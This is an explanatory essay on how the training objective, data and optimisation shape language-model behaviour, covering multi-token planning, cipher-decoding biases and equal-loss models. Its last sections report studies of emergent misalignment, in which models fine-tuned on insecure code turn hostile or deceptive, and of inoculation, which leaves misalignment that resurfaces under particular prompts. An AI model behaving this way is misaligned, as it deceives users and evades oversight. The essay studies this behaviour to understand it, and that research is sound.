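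During next-token training, the model receives the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. Given the 2, it can find the 6 by looking for a link that begins with 2, and it can find the 7 in the same way. Only the first step depends on the goal. Models quickly learn to follow links, and after that the later steps contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Only the first step is left to train the model to trace a path back from the goal, and that signal is too weak for the model to learn how.

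The models reached perfect accuracy on as many as 200,000 training maps, but on new maps of the same shape their first step was random, so with two paths they were right half the time. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, nearly all the models followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Mamba, a different type of network from the transformer, also failed.

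A model that plans and a model that has memorised the first step of every training map both have a loss near zero on the training maps. On new maps with two paths, the planner's loss on the first step would still be near zero, while a model that gives each path a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693. Guessing therefore does not minimise the next-token loss. Someone who considered only the loss on new maps would predict that training produces a planner. That prediction fails because gradient descent does not find the planner.

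Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, kept the data the same but changed the training objective so that models predicted several upcoming tokens at once. In the tests, the models still wrote one token at a time. On maps with two paths, training to predict two tokens at once gave 100% accuracy after half a million examples, while next-token training stayed at 50% however much data was used.

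Huang and colleagues also used maps that branch at every step, so that following links is never enough. On these maps, next-token training improved with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. The difference between the two methods was very large in 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that requires choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition holds. It was small in Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target.

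| Tokens predicted at once in training | 3-SAT | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 60.3% |
| 2 | 28.2% | 60.4% |
| 5 | 82.8% | 62.8% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 64.9% |

They proved how the extra prediction helps on a small version of the path task. It gives the first layer a separate training signal to attend to the goal, and the second layer then finds the step that leads there. With next-token training, the signals to the two layers are mixed, and neither layer learns its part. All the models in the table output next-token probabilities when someone uses them, so that description doesn't distinguish the model that solves 10% of the logic puzzles from the one that solves 87%.

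These experiments support a causal claim about the formula alone, because the data did not change. But the size of the effect depends on the data. Bachmann and Nagarajan kept next-token training and had the model write the path from the goal back to the start. Each step then has only one possible link, and even small models learned the task. The models also answered backwards in the test, so this changed the task as well as the training data. Changing the formula adds 50 percentage points when the path runs forwards, but could add little when it runs backwards. The formula therefore has no fixed share of the credit for success, just as S has no fixed share of the credit for an AS child's fitness.

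Reordering the tokens does not always help. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built open-ended tasks that resemble wordplay, where a joke's punchline comes last but its author has to think of it first. In one task, a model has to name two "siblings" and then their shared parent. If there are 100 parents with 50 children each, a model that picks the parent before it outputs the siblings needs to learn about 5,000 parent-child links. A next-token model tends instead to learn which sibling follows which, across about 250,000 pairs. Other tasks, such as naming three mutually connected points, have no natural order, so reordering would not help.

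Nagarajan and colleagues scored models by the share of their answers that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. Multi-token training raised the score of a model with two billion weights on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on the two that involve finding connections. Smaller transformers gained much less or nothing. Nagarajan and colleagues cite evidence that another multi-token method makes small models worse.

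Multi-token training helps large models with tasks that require looking ahead but can hurt small models. By Sober's uniform-effect requirement, it would therefore not cause better performance in a population that includes small models. Stating the two effects separately is more informative, and both are causal claims that an experimenter can test by changing the training objective.

### Predicting behaviour from the objective

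In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues reasoned in the other direction, from the objective to what models would do. They compared the quirks of LLMs to human back pain and the love of fatty food, which make sense given the conditions people evolved in. They argued that because LLMs learn to predict words in internet text, the models should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

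Decoding a shift cipher is such a task. Each letter stands for the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the steps are the same for every message. But when a model's decoding of a word is uncertain, its output may be biased towards common words. If the evidence from the letters favours a rare word over a similar-looking one by 3 to 1, but the similar word is ten times as common in text, the combined odds are 10 to 3 in favour of the common word.

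*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested the prediction on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. o1 decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. It also tended to use more tokens on improbable answers, in this and three other tasks. The pattern therefore persisted after a later stage of training with a different objective, though a result from a 2024 model does not reliably indicate the size of the effect in current models.

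The experiment varied the message but not the training objective. It shows that the probability of an answer affects accuracy, but the link to training rests on an argument. That argument depends on the data as much as on the objective. Next-token training on random strings would not lead a model to favour English sentences, while training it to fill in hidden words in internet text probably would. McCoy and colleagues derive the prediction from the task, the text and the statistical nature of neural networks. The result is good evidence for a claim about the objective and its data together, but the name "embers of autoregression" suggests more about left-to-right prediction than the result can establish.

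### Different models with the same loss

Two models with the same loss on the same data can behave differently, so the objective doesn't explain everything about a model. Suppose the logit for "pepper" after "salt and" is the sum of two weights, one that responds to "salt" and one that responds to "and". The loss is lowest when the sum is 0.847, which makes the probability 0.7, however the sum is split between the weights.

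Gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts. If they start at 0 and 0, they end at about 0.42 each. If they start at 1 and −1, they end at about 1.42 and −0.58. The two models have the same loss and give the same answer after "salt and". After "salt or", where only the "salt" weight applies, the first gives "pepper" a probability of 0.60 and the second gives it 0.81. The objective was the same in every sense, so this difference came from the starting weights.

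*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports such differences in real language models, by comparing their performance on later tasks:

- Models that trained for longer did better than earlier versions of themselves, even after the pretraining loss had stopped falling.
- Models from standard training did better than adversarially trained ones with the same loss.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss.

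Longer training is the cleanest comparison because the formula, data and network stay the same. The paper attributes the improvement to an implicit bias, the training procedure's tendency to reach some low-loss settings of the weights rather than others. In Brandon's terms, the final loss does not screen off the history of training from the model's later behavior, so knowing how long training lasted improves predictions of that behavior even when the loss is known.

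This counts against explaining such differences by the objective on either reading. The objective still matters, because it determines which settings have a low loss.

### Changing a prompt during fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, a few words of data can have a large effect. Researchers found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user could also become hostile or deceptive in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning loss was ordinary cross-entropy, and none of the training examples contained hostile conversations.

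Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), kept the bad answers as training targets and added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the start of each example. They then tested the models without it. In all three settings, misalignment was much lower than after fine-tuning without the instruction, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

A likely explanation is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. Suppose a model normally gives a bad answer a probability of 1%, but gives it 90% when told to be evil. The slope of the loss with respect to the answer's logit is then −0.99 without the instruction and −0.10 with it. Without the instruction, training at first pushes about ten times harder toward the bad answer, and more of that push is likely to affect conversations in general.

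The two groups of models shared the same formula, so the formula alone did not cause the difference between them. The instruction changed the loss for each setting of the weights, so the objective did cause the difference if "objective" means the formula with its data. But that loss covers only the training prompts. A model could have any degree of hostility in other conversations with the same loss, so the explanation also has to include how the network generalizes from one prompt to another.

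*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) intervenes earlier, between pretraining and fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one of its models gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions like those in the training data, against 49% for a comparison model. On other kinds of question the rates were 17% and 41%. Material about rogue behaviour or misuse also helped, although it was not specifically about risky advice. The effect of fine-tuning therefore depends partly on what the model has already learned. An inoculation prompt worked better than the earlier intervention on questions like those in the training data, and about equally well on the others.

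Inoculation seems to confine misalignment to certain contexts more than it removes it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), named for this pattern, reports that versions of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code under the "evil assistant" instruction gave misaligned answers under some new instructions, including harmless ones such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". The original model and one fine-tuned on secure code did not. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) cites further evidence that restoring or paraphrasing the training instruction brings the broader misalignment back. A model can therefore have a low rate of misalignment under ordinary prompts and a high rate under particular ones, much as an average fitness can hide opposite effects beside different partners.
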